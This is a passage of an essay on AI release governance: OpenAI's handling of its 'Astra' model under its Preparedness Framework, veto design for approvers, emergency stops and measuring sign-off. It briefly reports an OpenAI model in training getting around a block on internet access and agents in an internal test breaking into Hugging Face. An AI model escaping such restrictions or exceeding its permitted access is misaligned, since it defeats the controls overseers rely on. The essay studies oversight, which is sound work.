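Critics object that OpenAI certified its own model by a standard it had not published. The Critical threshold was public, but the framework did not define what safeguards would be good enough once a model reached it, and only required the company to halt further development until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". They call this circular, because the company can end the halt by writing a standard and then deciding its safeguards meet that standard.

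In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August, 11 days after the finding about Astra, OpenAI still described the revision as future work. It had also allowed some Astra training to continue under stricter controls. This was consistent with the framework only if OpenAI had already specified a suitable standard internally. Otherwise, the framework called for a complete halt. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had specified such a standard.

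OpenAI did publish its reasons and many test results on 1 September, two days before the release. It also said the safeguards had to prevent malicious users from developing attacks, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But it did not publish pass marks. For example, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the test requests without saying whether a rate of 85% would have stopped the release.

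Like OpenAI's, other developers' policies tend to define the capability that triggers action more precisely than the evidence that allows work to resume. A company may struggle to set exact standards for a model it hasn't built yet, and it has good reason to keep some details of its defences secret, since publishing them all could help attackers. But it can still set a pass mark before the final tests and give it to an outsider to hold. OpenAI did something similar when it recorded its predictions before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking.

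Outside assessors could hold such a record. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The programme started after both Astra decisions, so it offers no evidence about how they were made.

### Whether several teams should hold a veto

When OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, one critic proposed giving a veto over risky releases to each of the four groups involved: the team that ran the tests, the advisory group, the company's leadership and the board. Any of them could also stop work in an emergency. The proposal drew on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had advised against launching in cold weather, but they had no veto, and managers overruled them.

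Requiring all four groups to sign off could prevent many bad releases. If each group would wrongly accept a bad release 30% of the time and they judged independently, all four would accept it less than 1% of the time. But if each would also wrongly refuse a good release 10% of the time, at least one would refuse it 34% of the time. If the retailer's new agent would reduce wrong refunds from 160 a day to 120, a refusal that delayed it unnecessarily for a week would lead to 280 more wrong refunds.

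Like evaluators that share a model, the four groups are likely to miss the same faults, especially if they all read the same summary. Each group may also read less carefully because it expects the others to find any problem.

Anthropic has given a different argument against stopping. In February it withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. The argument deserves some weight, but careless laboratories can use it too. It is much weaker for a retailer, whose customers don't benefit from a faulty refund agent just because a competitor has one.

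A narrower veto would avoid many of the false refusals. The retailer's privacy officer could block a release only over a risk to customers' data, and the refunds manager only over harm from wrong refund decisions. Each would have to give a written reason, and the managing director could not overrule them without informing the board.

### What makes refusal possible

Approvers need criteria written before the results arrive. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it released the update despite its testers' unease. In August 2026 it had a written definition of Critical capability, and a few days of results were enough for it to stop work. Other things had also changed, including the models and the public's attention, but a decision to stop is much easier to defend when results meet a written definition than when something feels wrong. The criteria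 should still leave room for an expert's impression, because the next fault may be one that nobody has defined.

The refunds manager also needs time to read the evidence. If it arrives on Friday afternoon for a Monday morning launch, she will probably read only the summary and sign. The retailer could give her five working days with the complete evidence, and let marketing announce a launch date only after she has decided. Her bonus should not depend on the launch, and the manager who wants the release should not be able to replace her during the review.

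Emergencies leave less time to decide, so the decision has to be easier. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around a block on internet access. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's limit for dismissing such an alarm was 30 minutes. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, but a person still has to give it.

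A record of refusals shows whether the approver ever uses her authority. It should also include releases that she delayed or that engineers changed because of her questions, since an approver who gets faults repaired early may seldom need to refuse. A low refusal rate could mean that the releases were good, that she improved them or that she didn't read the evidence. Recording her reasons and the resulting changes would help to distinguish these explanations.

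Protection matters most when a refusal proves unnecessary. If the retailer punishes the manager for one such refusal, she and her successors will learn to approve releases. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework and request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. This helps staff challenge a decision, but it gives them less power than a right to refuse would.

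Whoever refuses sign-off must also specify what the refusal stops. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some new models might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays an Axios report. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories. That would protect customers from the models, but Anthropic acknowledges that it would not eliminate the risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in an internal test at the time.

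### Data that could settle the dispute

A company could test its approvers by giving each of them 20 evidence packages, half with a known serious flaw, and counting how many flawed releases they stop and how many good ones they refuse. Some of the flaws should be ones the automatic gate misses, because an approver who stops only what the gate would stop does not change what is released.

To measure how sign-off affects real releases, a company could randomly assign low-risk changes to two groups. Both would go through the same tests and review by a colleague, but only one would need a named approver. Suppose 2% of changes without an approver cause a serious fault, and an approver halves that to 1%. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power as in the canary calculations, the study would need about 2,300 changes in each group. A retailer that makes ten such changes a week would need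 almost nine years, so several companies would have to combine their results. They should also count the days of delay and the faults that remain in service while changes wait for approval.

Laboratories can't safely test the effect of sign-off by randomly removing the approver for models that might carry out cyberattacks, and they release too few models for such a study. They could instead record the test results, each reviewer's recommendation, who made the decision and what changed before release. OpenAI's framework already requires the company to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning. If OpenAI published each recommendation beside the final decision, outsiders could count how often its leadership overruled a warning and compare those releases with the rest.
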